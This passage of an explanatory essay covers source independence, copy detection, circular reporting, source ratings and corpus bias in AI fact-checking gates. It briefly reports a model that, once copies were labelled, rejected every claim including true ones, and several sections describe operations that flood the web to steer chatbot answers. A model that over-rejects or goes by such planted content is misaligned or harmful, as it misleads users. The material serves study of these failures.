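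The results call for caution because Claude, Anthropic's model, did nearly all the reading and judging, and the only human reviewer was a law student who looked at examples. Several of the study's quality controls failed, including one for the search behind the 95.5% figure, which Gracia then revised and retested successfully. Gracia co-founded a company that develops tools for this kind of measurement. Gracia discloses all of this, and the main finding about EU law is simple enough that a large error seems unlikely.

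Gracia counted only corrections to a single language version of an act, so the mistake in the French directive was probably absent from the German and Spanish texts. A gate that also had one of those texts could at least have detected a contradiction.

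## Independent sources and sources that copy one another

The German and Spanish texts would not have helped anyone catch a mistake in the draft on which every version of the directive was based, because each translator would have carried it over. Whether a second text helps catch an error in the first depends on how the error got there.

Two sources are independent about a claim if, given the truth of the matter, one source's saying it makes the other no more likely to say it. For sources A and B,

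P(B says it | A says it, claim true) = P(B says it | claim true)

and the same has to hold when the claim is false. The words "given the truth" matter, because good sources agree on most things simply by being right. Berti-Equille, Das Sarma and colleagues (2009), in *Sailing the Information Ocean with Awareness of Currents*, give the example of the booksellers Barnes & Noble and Borders, whose catalogues would look much alike even if neither had ever seen the other's.

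Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false before any source is checked, and each source states it with probability 0.9 if it is true and 0.1 if it is false.

| Who states the claim | Odds that it is true | Probability |
|---|---|---|
| One source | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |
| Two independent sources | 81 to 1 | 0.988 |
| Two sources, with an even chance that one copied the other | 15.5 to 1 | 0.94 |
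| Two sources, one certainly a copy | 9 to 1 | 0.90 |

If there is an even chance that one source copied the other, both state a true claim with probability ½ × 0.9 + ½ × 0.81 = 0.855, and a false one with probability ½ × 0.1 + ½ × 0.01 = 0.055. The probability that the claim is true is therefore 0.855 / (0.855 + 0.055), or about 0.94. Even a 10% chance of copying nearly doubles the probability that the claim is false, from 1.2% to 2.3%. Independent sources so rarely make the same mistake that copying accounts for over half of the cases where both are wrong.

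### Owners, wording and web addresses

Nobody can tell whether two texts are independent just by looking at them, so editors and engineers tend to rely on differences in ownership, wording or web address, which are poor evidence of independence.

*Copies Are Not Confirmations* (Metales, Grabenheinrich and Metales, 2026) linked 18.9% of 200,000 English news articles from 6,877 outlets to a near-copy at another outlet's web address. The true share is probably higher, because the sample held only about 28% of the full collection and many articles' copies were outside it. The team labelled 150 matched pairs with an AI assistant's help. Of these, 52 were the same agency story, 40 came from papers with the same owner, 22 were syndicated, eight reproduced the same press release and one was a republished article. The other 27 were false matches, on text such as login pages. Checking ownership would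 probably have missed most of the real copies.

Comparing wording is no more reliable for detecting copied articles. The team had three language models each rewrite the same 200 articles as a different newspaper might report them. Text comparison detected 92% of lightly edited reprints but none of the 600 rewrites. Independent sources can also be mistaken for copies. For example, two reporters from the same newspaper who each saw a car crash can give nearly independent accounts of it, even though they share an owner and a web address.

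Fifty newspapers that run the same AP report are therefore strong evidence that AP sent it out, but they add nothing to the original report as evidence that it is true, unless one of them also called a witness. Language models often treat the copies as separate evidence anyway. Metales and colleagues showed four models false claims about invented people, so that the models had only the reports to go on, and recorded how often the models accepted a claim.

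| Model | One report | Three identical copies from different outlets | The same copies, with a note that they are one source |
|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 (3 billion parameters) | 6% | 71% | 74% |
| phi4 (14 billion parameters) | 21% | 90% | 82% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 93% | 100% | 79% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 64% | 76% | 0% |

A model that ignored copies would have the same figure in all three columns. Llama and phi4 treated reprints as confirmation and ignored the note. When the three copies came from one outlet, Llama accepted none of the claims, so it seems to have been counting outlet names. Gemini 2.5 Pro made the opposite error, rejecting every claim, including the true ones, when it should have treated the labelled copies like a single report. These are small or superseded models and the percentages will have changed, but an operator can't assume that telling a model about copies will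 make it weigh them properly.

### Officials with the same informant

Now suppose two officials confirm a claim without having talked to each other, but both heard it from the same person. Each could have misunderstood independently, so the second confirmation adds some evidence. Say the informant is right 95% of the time and each official garbles the message about one time in eighteen, which makes each official alone right 90% of the time, as before. Two confirmations then raise the probability from 0.90 to about 0.947. More officials can't raise it past 0.95, because their agreement can rule out misunderstandings but not a mistake by the informant.

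Dependence comes in degrees. Shao, Rezaei and Kamali (2026), in *Double counting in LLM evidence fusion*, calculated how many independent reports three agreeing reports from one source are worth when each report alone is right 65% of the time. The answer is three if their errors are unrelated, about 1.7 if the errors correlate at 0.3, about 1.3 if they correlate at 0.6, and one if the reports are exact copies. A rule that counts each source once is right only for exact copies. When Shao and colleagues gave that rule to Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6.1 Sol, both models followed it in all 744 cases where the errors were unrelated. This discarded good evidence and moved their answers further from the correct probability.

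### The New York Times and Iraq's weapons

On May 26, 2004, the *New York Times* published *The Times and Iraq*, an editors' note on its coverage of Iraq before and just after the invasion. The editors wrote that many of the faulty articles depended at least partly on Iraqi informants, defectors and exiles who wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown. American officials "eagerly confirmed" these accounts and later acknowledged that they had sometimes fallen for misinformation from the same exiles.

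Enkin describes the episode as reliance on a single source. The editors' account is more worrying, because a reporter with an exile's story and an official's confirmation has satisfied a two-source rule, with sources in different countries who work for different employers. Tom Rosenstiel, in PBS's *The New York Times WMD Coverage*, said the paper had often checked with people friendly to its original sources, which made the checking "in a sense" a closed circle.

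Circular sourcing could also mislead the audience. On September 8, 2002, the *Times* led with a report, which relied heavily on administration officials, that Iraq was trying to buy aluminium tubes for making nuclear fuel. The same day, Vice President Dick Cheney discussed the tubes on television and attributed the information to the *Times*. A viewer who had read the paper that morning could mistake the newspaper and the vice president for independent sources, though both had the information from the administration.

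The tubes story doesn't completely fit the pattern. According to the editors, it came from the best American intelligence sources then available, not from defectors. Its main fault was how it handled dissent. Hints that the tubes might not suit nuclear work appeared 1,700 words into a 3,600-word article. Five days later, *Times* reporters learned that the intelligence agencies disagreed about the tubes, and the paper put that deep in a story on page A13. Better tracing of sources would have helped with the exiles' stories, but for the tubes story the paper needed to look for people who disagreed.

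### Claims that come back as their own support

Suppose someone adds a false middle name to a politician's Wikipedia article. A reporter on deadline copies it into a profile, and a Wikipedia editor then cites the profile as the source for the name. This is called circular reporting. A careful reader might have doubted the name when it had no footnote, but now Wikipedia and the newspaper appear to support each other, and anyone who deletes the name would be removing a cited statement.

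A gate that saved both pages on Saturday would count two sources. But Wikipedia keeps every version of its articles with the date, which shows when the name was added. If the name was in Wikipedia before the newspaper printed it, Wikipedia can't have got it from the newspaper. That is a good reason not to count both, though it doesn't prove that the newspaper copied Wikipedia, since the reporter may have seen a birth certificate.

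AI could produce the same loop with less effort. A chatbot gives a wrong answer, several websites publish it in different words, and a gate that searches the web finds several pages that support it. These pages are worse for the gate than ordinary unreliable ones because they repeat the model's own mistakes. *Provenance and Authorization in Autobiographical Language Models* (2026) proposes a bookkeeping rule under which a claim that passes through five summaries still has one origin. The rule depends on complete records, because a missing link makes a summary look like a new source.

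Metales and colleagues' best test for detecting AI rewrites counts how many of the names, dates and figures in a later article are missing from an earlier one. A reporter who covers an event separately usually adds a new witness or number, while a model rewriting an article mostly keeps the details it was given. The test caught 81–91% of the three models' rewrites and wrongly flagged only one of 100 independent reports. When phi4 was instructed to invent extra details, the test caught 74% of its rewrites. It caught only 17% of the articles that journalists had based on a shared source, because journalists add their own details.

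The team tested whole news articles, but a web page that repeats one sentence from a chatbot may contain too few names and figures to compare. A simpler precaution is to give more weight to pages published before the chatbots were released.

### Detecting copies from shared mistakes

*Epistemic Sybil Resistance* (2026) proves that no rule can be right both when two sources are copies and when they are independent if it uses only what they say about a claim and how reliable each one is, because the two cases look identical. Detecting copying requires other evidence, such as dates, agency credits or what the same sources say about other things.

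Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava, in *Integrating Conflicting Data* (2009), look for copying by comparing the sources' claims about other things. In their example, five sources list where five computer scientists work. Only A is right about all five scientists. D and E copied from C, and E introduced another error.

| | A | B | C | D | E |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stonebraker | MIT | Berkeley | MIT | MIT | Microsoft |
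| Dewitt | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Wisconsin | Wisconsin | Wisconsin |
| Bernstein | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research | Microsoft Research |
| Carey | UC Irvine | AT&T | BEA | BEA | BEA |
| Halevy | Google | Google | Washington | Washington | Washington |

A majority vote gives the wrong answers for Dewitt, Carey and Halevy. Counting matches between sources does little to reveal copying, because A and B also agree on three of the five answers. But those three are all correct, while C, D and E share three false ones. Each question has one right answer and many possible wrong ones, so independent sources seldom make the same error. Berti-Equille and colleagues compare this to how teachers catch pupils who copy in a multiple-choice quiz.

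To put numbers on it, let ε be the chance that a source errs, n the number of possible wrong answers, and c the share of a copier's answers that it copies. Independent sources give the same true answer with probability (1 − ε)² and the same false one with probability ε²/n. If one source copies the other, those probabilities become

same true answer: c(1 − ε) + (1 − c)(1 − ε)²

same false answer: cε + (1 − c)ε²/n

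With ε = 0.1, n = 10 and c = 0.8, the comparison on each item comes out as follows.

| The two sources give | If independent | If one copies | Effect on the odds of copying |
|---|---|---|---|
| The same true answer | 0.81 | 0.882 | multiplied by 1.09 |
| The same false answer | 0.001 | 0.080 | multiplied by 80 |
| Different answers | 0.189 | 0.038 | divided by 5 |

One shared mistake is about as strong a sign of copying as fifty shared correct answers. Suppose we start with a 20% chance that one source copied the other, then find that they agree on 19 of 20 items. If all 19 shared answers are true, the chance of copying stays at 20%, because the single disagreement cancels the agreements. If one of the 19 is false, the chance rises to about 95%.

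Detecting copying this way requires knowing which answers are false, which is what the check is meant to find out. Dong and colleagues therefore start with a provisional estimate of the truth, use it to estimate which sources copy which, reduce the weight of the copiers' votes, and estimate the truth again, repeating these steps until the estimate stops changing. A copier keeps part of its vote because it may have found some answers independently. To tell which of two sources is the copier, they look for the one whose shared answers are much more or less accurate than its other answers.

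One study tested copy detection on 877 online bookstores that listed authors for 1,263 computer science books, and checked the results against the covers of 100 books. A simple vote among the stores gave the right author list for 71% of those books. Detecting copying raised that to 83%, and also weighting stores by accuracy and allowing for similar lists raised it to 89%. Popularity was a bad guide to accuracy, since a vote among only the ten most-copied stores was right for 58%.

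In simulations with many copiers, weighting sources by accuracy without checking for copying did worse than a simple vote. A source that others copy agrees with the apparent majority, so it looks accurate and gains more weight.

The method has gaps. *A Survey on Truth Discovery* (2015) notes that it becomes ineffective when sources copy from a good one, since there are few mistakes to share. Independent sources may well repeat a popular myth and be mistaken for copiers, so one version of Dong and colleagues' model gives common errors less weight. Deliberate copiers can also hide by copying a smaller share of their answers. In one simulation, it took around 500 planted sources to establish a single falsehood when they copied 80% of their answers, but only six when they copied half. Bookstores list the same few facts in the same format, whereas a gate that reads prose would first have to extract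 comparable claims from each source.

Even a good copy detector may not be enough to support a fixed two-source rule. If it catches each copy 92% of the time and its misses are unrelated, someone who publishes ten copies has a 57% chance that at least one will pass as a second source (1 − 0.92¹⁰). In practice, misses may cluster, which would make this less likely. When Metales and colleagues generated 20 sets of ten rewrites, at least one rewrite got past the test of names and figures in 15% of the sets, compared with the 46% expected if misses were unrelated.

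### A system modelled on hadith scholarship

Copy detection is a way to reconstruct which sources copied which when nobody recorded it. *Grading the Narrators* (Raja, 2026) describes a system that records this history from the start. Its method comes from the Muslim scholars who decided which hadith, or reported sayings of the Prophet Muhammad, to accept. They attached to every saying the full chain of people who had passed it on, and graded each person's honesty and precision in biographical records.

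In Raja's system, the narrators are websites, text-extraction programs, language models and people. For each claim, the system stores the ordered chain of narrators from the origin to the answer, with times and version numbers. It also stores the period for which the claim is valid and whatever has replaced it. A separate register grades each narrator by subject, because a model may be good on dates and bad on equations. The grades are reliable, acceptable, weak and rejected. A chain gets the grade of its lowest-graded narrator, and a chain with a gap can't be graded above weak.

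A claim can move up a grade if independent chains also carry it. Those chains must share no narrator, model family or upstream source, and at least one must meet a minimum grade, so weak chains alone can't raise a claim's grade, however many there are. Hadith scholars used the word *madār* for the person through whom apparently separate chains all run. The informant behind the two officials is in that position.

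Raja tested the upgrade rule on three collections of text.

| Texts | Sentences | Pairs tested | Upgrades | Control cases |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Introductions to 12 articles, with artificial chains | 215 | 136 | 68 | none |
| 30 articles in English Wikipedia and their Simple English versions | 10,544 | 603 | 603 | 8 of 8 correct |
| Two physics textbooks | 22,372 | 104 | 104 | none |

The system correctly refused an upgrade in all eight control cases: no matching text, a shared model family, corroborating chains below the minimum grade, a rejected narrator in the original chain, a claim already at the top grade, a shared upstream source, too few independent chains, and an empty corpus.

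Raja concedes that the Wikipedia test checks whether the mechanism works and doesn't settle whether the sources are independent. Both encyclopedias are Wikimedia projects, and people often write Simple English articles by simplifying the English ones. This concession matters more than the perfect score, because the system upgraded every pair, including any in which one sentence was a simplified copy of the other. It can refuse to upgrade a pair with a shared source only when its records show that source. The textbooks are a better test, since they have different authors and publishers, but Raja ran no controls on them. In both tests, Raja also artificially gave one narrator a weak grade so that there would be something to upgrade, and didn't measure whether upgraded claims were true more often.

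In a larger experiment on 20,000 physics claims with deliberately added errors, the system released no corrupted claims, but it released only 4.8% of all claims. Raja blames the low rate on a crude content check that couldn't judge most sentences. The register also never graded the worst narrator, a program that corrupted 18% of what it handled, because too few of its claims were audited.

### Tracing a claim instead of adding sources

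A gate needs a second source that doesn't share the error most likely in the first. The two sources can have other things in common, and they always will to some degree. Physics textbooks descend from earlier textbooks, but two that draw on the same earlier book are still a good check on each other's misprints. Reporters in a capital city likewise read one another and lunch with the same officials.

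If the most likely error is at the origin, finding the origin is often more useful than adding another source. In the opening example, extra copies cannot raise the probability above 0.90. Tracing the claim to a court record that is right 99% of the time raises it to 0.99, slightly higher than a second fully independent source would. Unlike another repetition, tracing can also lower the probability, if the origin turns out to be an unsigned web page or an exile with a motive. *LaunderBench* (2026), citing work by Wineburg and McGrew, notes that expert fact-checkers leave a page and trace repeated claims to a common origin instead of counting the repetitions.

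Some AI tests now require this. *Benchmarking and Training Reward Models for Cross-Source Evidence Grounding in Search Agents* (2026) tells its evaluating model to trace "the EVIDENCE ROOT, not the outlet", so that reposts and reprinted press releases count once. But a model may recognise a common origin and still fail to adjust for it. *Recognizing Study Lineage Is Not Enough* (2026) reports that models give too much credit to several papers from one medical trial. A gate shouldn't simply discard the later papers, because a new analysis of the same patients can add relevant detail even though it isn't a second study.

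Tracing where sources got their information takes longer than counting them, and sometimes it leads to a source nobody will name. In December 2001 the *Times* reported on its front page that Adnan Ihsan Saeed al-Haideri, an Iraqi defector, had worked on secret weapons facilities in wells, villas and a Baghdad hospital. Another official's confirmation would have added little if that official had heard the claim from the Iraqi exiles. In early 2004, American officials took al-Haideri to Iraq to point out the sites but found no evidence that anyone had used them for weapons.

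## Source ratings and the biases of a chosen corpus

A reference is biased on a subject if its errors or omissions lean in one direction. The exiles wanted Saddam Hussein overthrown, and the misinformation that reached the *Times* supported that aim. A careless informant would have understated Iraq's weapons programmes about as often as he overstated them. If an archive gets 5% of its crime figures wrong, some too high and some too low, someone who reads many of its articles will still have roughly the right idea of how dangerous the city is, but reading more articles won't help if the same 5% are all too high.

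Omissions count towards bias, although they didn't count towards the reference error rate. An archive can also be biased when it gives each side equal space. If nine of the ten true facts about a proposal favour it, an archive that reports one fact for it and one against is biased against the proposal.

Bias can enter a corpus when the operator chooses which sources to admit, and when those sources choose what to cover and how to word it. Bias in coverage is the hardest to notice, because every sentence in the corpus may still be true.

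### True sentences and one-sided answers

Suppose a town is about to vote on closing its main street to cars. A chatbot drafts an answer about the plan with ten true facts, five for closure and five against. The reference corpus is the archive of a local paper whose editors want the street closed. The paper has never printed anything false about the plan, but it has reported four of the favourable facts and only one of the unfavourable ones.

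| | Facts for closure | Facts against closure |
|---|---|---|
| In the model's draft | 5 | 5 |
| Supported, so released | 4 | 1 |
| Unsupported, so withheld | 1 | 4 |

A gate that filters turns an even draft into an answer with four facts for closure and one against. Everything the user reads is true, so the gate would get a perfect score on a test of the released answers' accuracy. A gate that attributes would release all ten facts but mark four of the five against closure as unsupported, and a reader could easily conclude that the opponents were making things up.

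More generally, if the corpus supports a share *c* of the first side's true claims and a share *d* of the other's, the gate multiplies the draft's ratio of first-side claims to other-side claims by *c*/*d*. Here that is 0.8/0.2, or 4. If the model learned from similar papers and its draft favors the first side six to four, the released answer favors it six to one.

Lai, Zou and colleagues (2026), in *Can RAG-Based QA Stay Neutral?*, study this kind of slant in real news, which they call informational bias. They took 1,907 sets of three articles on the same issue, from a left-leaning, a centre and a right-leaning outlet, and wrote a question for each set that any of its articles could answer alone. A model answered from each article separately, and the team split the answers into about 71,400 facts. Roughly two-thirds of the facts had a counterpart in another outlet's account. The other 24,400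 or so came from one side only, and the team's classifier labelled about 5,200 of them slanted, meaning that their selection could sway a reader. A gate that held only one side's articles would have difficulty supporting many of those 24,400 facts, even though its articles could answer every question.

Adding the other sides' articles does not fully remove the bias. When Lai and colleagues gave models all three articles, the answers still repeated slanted facts from some sides more than from others. Newer and larger models were no less biased. The most favoured side changed between model generations, so a fixed political preference is unlikely to explain the bias. Four methods reduced the bias mostly by shortening the answers, which also removed neutral facts.

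The labels are debatable, since people agreed only moderately on which facts were slanted. One of the paper's own examples is debatable too. The model was asked how Republican Dan Bishop's association with Donald Trump influenced his victory in a North Carolina special election, held after allegations of illegal ballot harvesting had voided the previous result. Its answer dwelt on Trump's rally for Bishop and treated the scandal as background, but some of that emphasis is fair because the question was about Trump's influence.

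### Which sources get in

A chatbot that searches the web accepts as a source whatever its search returns. In September 2026, NewsGuard, an American company that sells ratings of news sites' reliability, published an audit of the sources seven chatbots cited on that year's midterm elections, looking for partisan sites made to resemble local newspapers. One of them, The Alaska Independent, belonged to American Independent Media. The Juneau Independent, a real local news outlet, had to tell readers that it had no connection with the site.

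Novaknown's *Election Chatbots Cited Partisan News Sites* (2026) reports that 48.2% of 168 answers cited at least one such site, and only one answer identified a cited site as partisan. In 7.7% of answers, a partisan site was the only source that the text named. The share of answers citing a partisan site ranged from 29.2% for Grok (7 of 24) to 70.8% for ChatGPT (17 of 24), but these samples are small, so the ranking is rough. NewsGuard built its prompts around twelve of these sites, so the overall share may well be lower for ordinary election questions.

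Left-leaning sites appeared in 36.3% of the answers and right-leaning ones in 11.9%. NewsGuard noted that the progressive networks had published much more often during the period, and a search that ignores who owns a site will mostly find whoever has published the most. The gap could therefore arise without any preference by the AI companies.

A single site can also influence chatbots' answers. *Chatbot election answers are dominated by one right-wing dude* (Werdmuller, 2026) quotes *Washington Post* tests of the Ballot Brief, a site that one man built with AI to influence what chatbots say about the election. ChatGPT cited it in 22% of its election answers and Microsoft's Copilot in 75%. Claude at first relied on established voter guides from nonprofits, but often linked to the Ballot Brief in the second round of tests. Companies can keep such sites out at least some of the time. *Websites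 pretending to be local news are boosting Democratic candidates* (Huo, 2026), an NPR report, found that ChatGPT picked up sites of unknown origin aimed at key House races, while Google's products avoided promoting them.

Chatbots did much better in an earlier test of outright falsehoods. In *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (2026), NPR and NewsGuard wrote two questions about each of 15 false stories spread by Russia, China and Iran or their allies. One question was neutral and the other was worded as if the story were true, such as why Ukraine had bombed a historic monastery that Russia had in fact shelled. They put the 30 questions to six chatbots and four search engines in July 2026. The chatbots debunked the stories about three-quarters of the time.

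To compare the tools, NPR counted only complete failures. A chatbot failed if nothing in its answer challenged the story, and a search engine failed if the only relevant links on its first page repeated the story uncritically. Chatbots failed less often than search engines, but the AI summaries above search results failed more often. Google's summaries debunked most of the stories, while Bing's failed to debunk most of the stories they appeared for. Google objected that the questions were rare and that many "failed" answers gave useful context. NewsGuard supplied both the false stories and the fact-checks that NPR graded against, so the test depends on NewsGuard's judgment.

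The AI answers cited state-controlled and state-aligned media about as often as the search engines linked to them, so the chatbots' advantage probably came from how they read their sources. ChatGPT, for example, pointed out that the reported number of signatures on a Taiwanese petition seemed to originate with Chinese state media. This kind of reading works when a story is false and somebody has published a correction. It doesn't help much with a partisan site that reports one candidate's successes accurately and leaves out the other's, because there is nothing to debunk. That may be why the same products looked good in August and bad in September.

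### How encyclopedias word things

In April 2019, Ohio's Republican governor, Mike DeWine, signed a bill that banned abortion once doctors could detect cardiac activity. Wikipedia states this plainly. Grokipedia, an encyclopedia written by the language model of Elon Musk's company xAI, opens its version of the sentence with "A longstanding pro-life advocate". Both encyclopedias support the claim that DeWine signed the bill. But if a gate replaces text, or the model writes its answer from the reference, the user may get the encyclopedia's wording along with the fact.

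*Grokipedia stretches the US political spectrum* (Koch and Posztos, 2026) compares the biographies of 1,614 American politicians on Wikipedia and Grokipedia. A classifier estimated how likely each sentence's author was to support conservatives and how likely to support liberals, and the difference between the two is the sentence's lean. For the 1,022 politicians with voting records in Congress, the lean rose with how conservatively the person had voted, by 0.210 per unit of ideology on Wikipedia and by 0.437 on Grokipedia.

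Grokipedia's biographies of Republicans were nearly all further right than Wikipedia's. Its biographies of Democrats were about the same on average, because those of the most liberal Democrats were further left and those of moderates further right. So Grokipedia seems to exaggerate everyone's politics, perhaps by describing each politician as their supporters would. A gate that checked answers against it would let through flattering claims about both parties.

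This doesn't show whether Wikipedia leans politically, because the classifier can't distinguish taking a side from describing one, and Koch and Posztos interpret only the differences between the two sites. *Grokipedia vs Wikipedia* (2026) summarises earlier work which found that Wikipedia's articles tend to be somewhat more negative about public figures on the right than about those on the left. That is some evidence of a political lean, though negative wording can also be accurate if the person did something bad. Another study found mostly left-leaning framing in both encyclopedias, but it compared only six pairs of articles.

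The evidence for a geographic lean is more indirect. Critics point out that Wikipedia's editors are predominantly Western, young, white and male, and that similar people wrote many of the works they cite. This is a good reason to expect thinner coverage of other places, but counting editors doesn't measure what the articles leave out. Studies of political lean in Wikipedia's citations are limited by missing scores. *Recommended Practices for NPOV Research on Wikipedia* (2025) notes that when Yang and Colavizza examined 29 million citations, they could match only 16.6% to a score for political polarization. The rest included books, journals and websites that nobody had scored.

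### Putting a rating into a gate

An operator worried about bad sources can buy or compile source ratings. The gate can then exclude low-rated sources, give them less weight, or show the ratings to the user.

NewsGuard excludes low-scoring sites from its own chatbot, NewsGuard AI, which launched in June with about 12,000 admitted publishers (NewsGuard, 2026). A site needs at least 60 out of 100 points on nine criteria to be admitted. *Reliability Estimation of News Media Sources* (2024) lists the points for several of them: 22 for not repeatedly publishing false content, 18 for gathering and presenting information responsibly, 12.5 for regularly correcting errors, and 7.5 for disclosing ownership and financing. A site could lose all 22 points for false content and still score 78, which is presumably why NewsGuard separately excludes any site that promotes provably false claims. But the newspaper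 in the street-closure example could still get a high score, since everything it printed was true.

Excluding sources reduces coverage. Einarsson, Einarsson and colleagues (2026), in *Curated retrieval versus open web search in public AI information services*, tested a University of Iceland service that answers questions about the European Union, before Iceland's referendum on resuming membership talks. The system answered 287 questions twice, once from about 670 vetted articles and once from the open web. Five social science students with a background in EU affairs reviewed the answers. They judged that the vetted articles answered the question in 48.5% of evaluations, compared with 91.5% for the web. However, they flagged at least one source as untrustworthy or irrelevant in 35% of the web answers.

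The articles dated from 2011 to 2013, so an up-to-date corpus would leave fewer questions unanswered. When the vetted articles contained an answer, the reviewers found the answers about as accurate as those from the web and more often fit to publish. The model's output usually indicated when the articles lacked an answer.

Asking a model to prefer good sources is much less effective than excluding bad ones. When Einarsson and colleagues put a list of trusted domains in the web-search instructions, the share of citations to those domains rose only from 12% to 21%. Small technical changes seemed to matter more. In the reviewed answers, the Icelandic outlets the system cited had audiences politically to the right of the population, and it never cited RÚV, the public broadcaster. When the team ran the same model on the same questions a few days apart, with a different format for recording citations,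 the lean disappeared and RÚV received 50 citations. An operator who checks the political balance of a system's sources would have to check again after every such change.

Weighting keeps the low-rated sources but makes them less likely to influence the result. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon (2026), in *Source-Aware Reranking for Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, multiply each document's similarity to the question by a weight for its type:

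score = similarity × source weight

Each source's similarity score is multiplied by a weight for its type, which is 0.95 for peer-reviewed work, 0.90 for government, 0.75 for established news, 0.50 for blogs and 0.35 for unknown sources. A government page with a similarity of only 0.6 therefore scores 0.54 and ranks above a blog with a similarity of 0.9, which scores 0.45. This is usually sensible for vaccines, but it would be a bad rule if the blogger had witnessed an event that the government was denying.

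In a test with 120 health documents and ten questions, weighting raised the share of relevant documents among the top five from 48% to 72%. The share of misleading documents, ten of which the researchers had planted, fell only from 32% to 28%, and it rose on two of the questions. The planted documents carried accurate labels such as "AI-generated", whereas a real propagandist would choose a more credible label. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon set the weights by hand and don't claim they are the best ones. A user who sees only the answer can't tell that a weight determined it.

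Labeling a source leaves users to decide whether to trust it. NewsGuard (2026) sells a $4.95-a-month browser extension that shows its scores next to the sources ChatGPT and Gemini cite. TASS, the Russian state news agency, gets 15 out of 100 and a warning to proceed with maximum caution. Labels don't reduce coverage, and users who distrust the rater can ignore them. But users have to notice the labels, which appear only after the chatbot has written its answer from the source. In the propaganda test, Meta AI presented a false story about Ukrainian soldiers as a French magazine's reporting and mentioned only in the sixth paragraph that it couldn't find official confirmation.

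There is little evidence yet on how much judging sources improves accuracy. Liu, Halfaker and colleagues (2026) report one preliminary trial in *ConflictScore*. Their method splits an answer into claims and labels each document separately as supporting, contradicting or irrelevant to each claim. If four of an answer's six claims have documents on both sides, the answer scores 0.67. A checker that stopped at the first supporting document would have passed all six. The model then receives the conflicts and answers again. On TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite common misconceptions, this raised the accuracy of the open model gpt-oss-20b from 82.60% to 85.03%. When the model also rated each document's trustworthiness first, accuracy rose only to 85.19%, or about one more right answer in 800 questions.

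The trial used one model's own judgments, so it doesn't rule out a larger gain from professional ratings. But one of the method's failures suggests a limit. A model had correctly answered that Singapore bans importing and selling chewing gum but not chewing it. After seeing the conflicts, it changed its answer because several documents it considered authoritative said chewing was illegal. Preferring authoritative sources would have made that mistake more likely.

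### The dispute over ratings

Different sets of source ratings mostly agree, which makes it harder to believe critics who argue that selecting sources by rating brings in the raters' politics. Lin, Lasser and colleagues (2023), in *High level of correspondence across different news domain quality rating sets*, compared six sets of expert ratings and found that they mostly ranked sites in a similar order, with correlations from 0.32 to 0.86. *From alternative conceptions of honesty to alternative facts* (2022) compared NewsGuard's ratings with a list compiled from other fact-checkers and academics. The two agreed closely about which of the 1,677 sites they had in common were unreliable (an alpha of 0.84, where 1 is perfect agreement).

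Similar rankings can still produce different corpora because excluding sources requires a cut-off. The scores below, which Lin and colleagues converted to a scale from 0 to 1, illustrate this near NewsGuard's threshold of 0.60.

| | NewsGuard | Media Bias/Fact Check | Ad Fontes Media | Panel of fact-checkers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New York Times | 1.00 | 0.83 | 0.81 | 1.00 |
| Chicago Tribune | 0.92 | 0.83 | 0.90 | 0.58 |
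| Fox News | 0.57 | 0.58 | 0.61 | 0.48 |
| Breitbart | 0.50 | 0.50 | 0.51 | 0.18 |
| Common Dreams | not published | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.03 |

The raters give Fox News almost identical scores, but a gate with this cut-off would admit it using Ad Fontes Media's score and exclude it using the others. Common Dreams, a progressive site, would pass easily with one rater and come last with another. Lin and colleagues stress that the scales aren't really comparable. An operator who changes raters therefore also has to reconsider the threshold. These scores are several years old and some will have changed.

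Agreement among raters doesn't fully answer the critics, because raters can share a bias just as copied sources share an error. Lin and colleagues concede that averaging the ratings would preserve any bias they all share. Every rater in the table scores the *Times* above Fox News, and the correlations fit both a defender's explanation that the *Times* has better standards and a critic's that journalists wrote the tests. Axios' *Popular chatbots amplify misinformation* (2025) adds that the American left and right increasingly differ over basic facts, so no chatbot could seem neutral to everyone.

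The critics have a stronger case when they object that ratings favour officials and established outlets. Koganti and Garrido-Lestache Belinchon openly give governments a weight of 0.90 and unclassified sources 0.35, so a new local paper starts at a disadvantage however good it is. On Iraq's weapons, a gate with those weights would have given more weight to the American officials who were repeating the exiles' stories. Einarsson and colleagues, who are not hostile to vetting, warn that an approved list concentrates editorial power in whoever maintains it, which is an awkward position for a public body.

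Defenders reply that refusing to rate sources also introduces a bias, because it favours whoever publishes most. The three-to-one difference between left-leaning and right-leaning sites in the election audit fits that argument, as does NewsGuard's count of 6.3 million articles that one Russian operation published in 2025 to spread 207 false claims. Axios' *Russian disinformation floods AI chatbots, study finds* (2025) describes a Moscow-based network called Pravda that floods the web mainly to influence chatbots rather than human readers. NewsGuard adds that many good publishers block AI companies that don't pay, while propagandists give their work away. NewsGuard has a commercial interest in this argument because it sells the ratings and a chatbot that shares revenue with publishers, but the argument could still be right.

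The propaganda test suggests that flooding often fails when reliable articles on the subject exist. Morgan Wack, a researcher at the University of Zurich whom NPR interviewed, has found that AI tools give inaccurate information more often when questionable sources are plentiful and reliable ones are scarce. Einarsson and colleagues cite similar research on Russian propaganda and expect the problem to be worse in a small language like Icelandic. The defenders' argument is therefore strongest for obscure local races and small languages. Raters are also least likely to have rated the sources in those cases, and a gate that excluded unrated sources would have the least to check against.

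## How far fact-checkers and annotators agree

A gate with a well-chosen corpus still has to decide whether a passage supports a claim, and trained people can disagree about that. In *How Does Response Length Affect Long-Form Factuality* (Zhao, Liu and colleagues, 2025), three annotators checked claims from biographies written by chatbots. One claim was that Pharaoh Ramesses III established the stability of Egypt. Articles about him say that he defended Egypt against outside threats. Some annotators counted that as support, while others objected that defending a country isn't the same as making it stable. Both readings are reasonable, but a gate that only releases or blocks the claim applies one of them, and the user doesn't see that the evidence could be read another way.

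### Raw agreement and kappa

Raw agreement is the share of claims on which two checkers give the same verdict. It flatters checkers who give one verdict nearly all the time, because they would often match even without reading the claims. Kappa corrects for this. If p₀ is the raw agreement and pₑ is the agreement expected by chance, given how often each checker uses each verdict, then

κ = (p₀ − pₑ) / (1 − pₑ)

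Suppose two checkers judge the same 100 claims.

| | B: supported | B: unsupported | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| A: supported | 80 | 5 | 85 |
| A: unsupported | 5 | 10 | 15 |
| Total | 85 | 15 | 100 |

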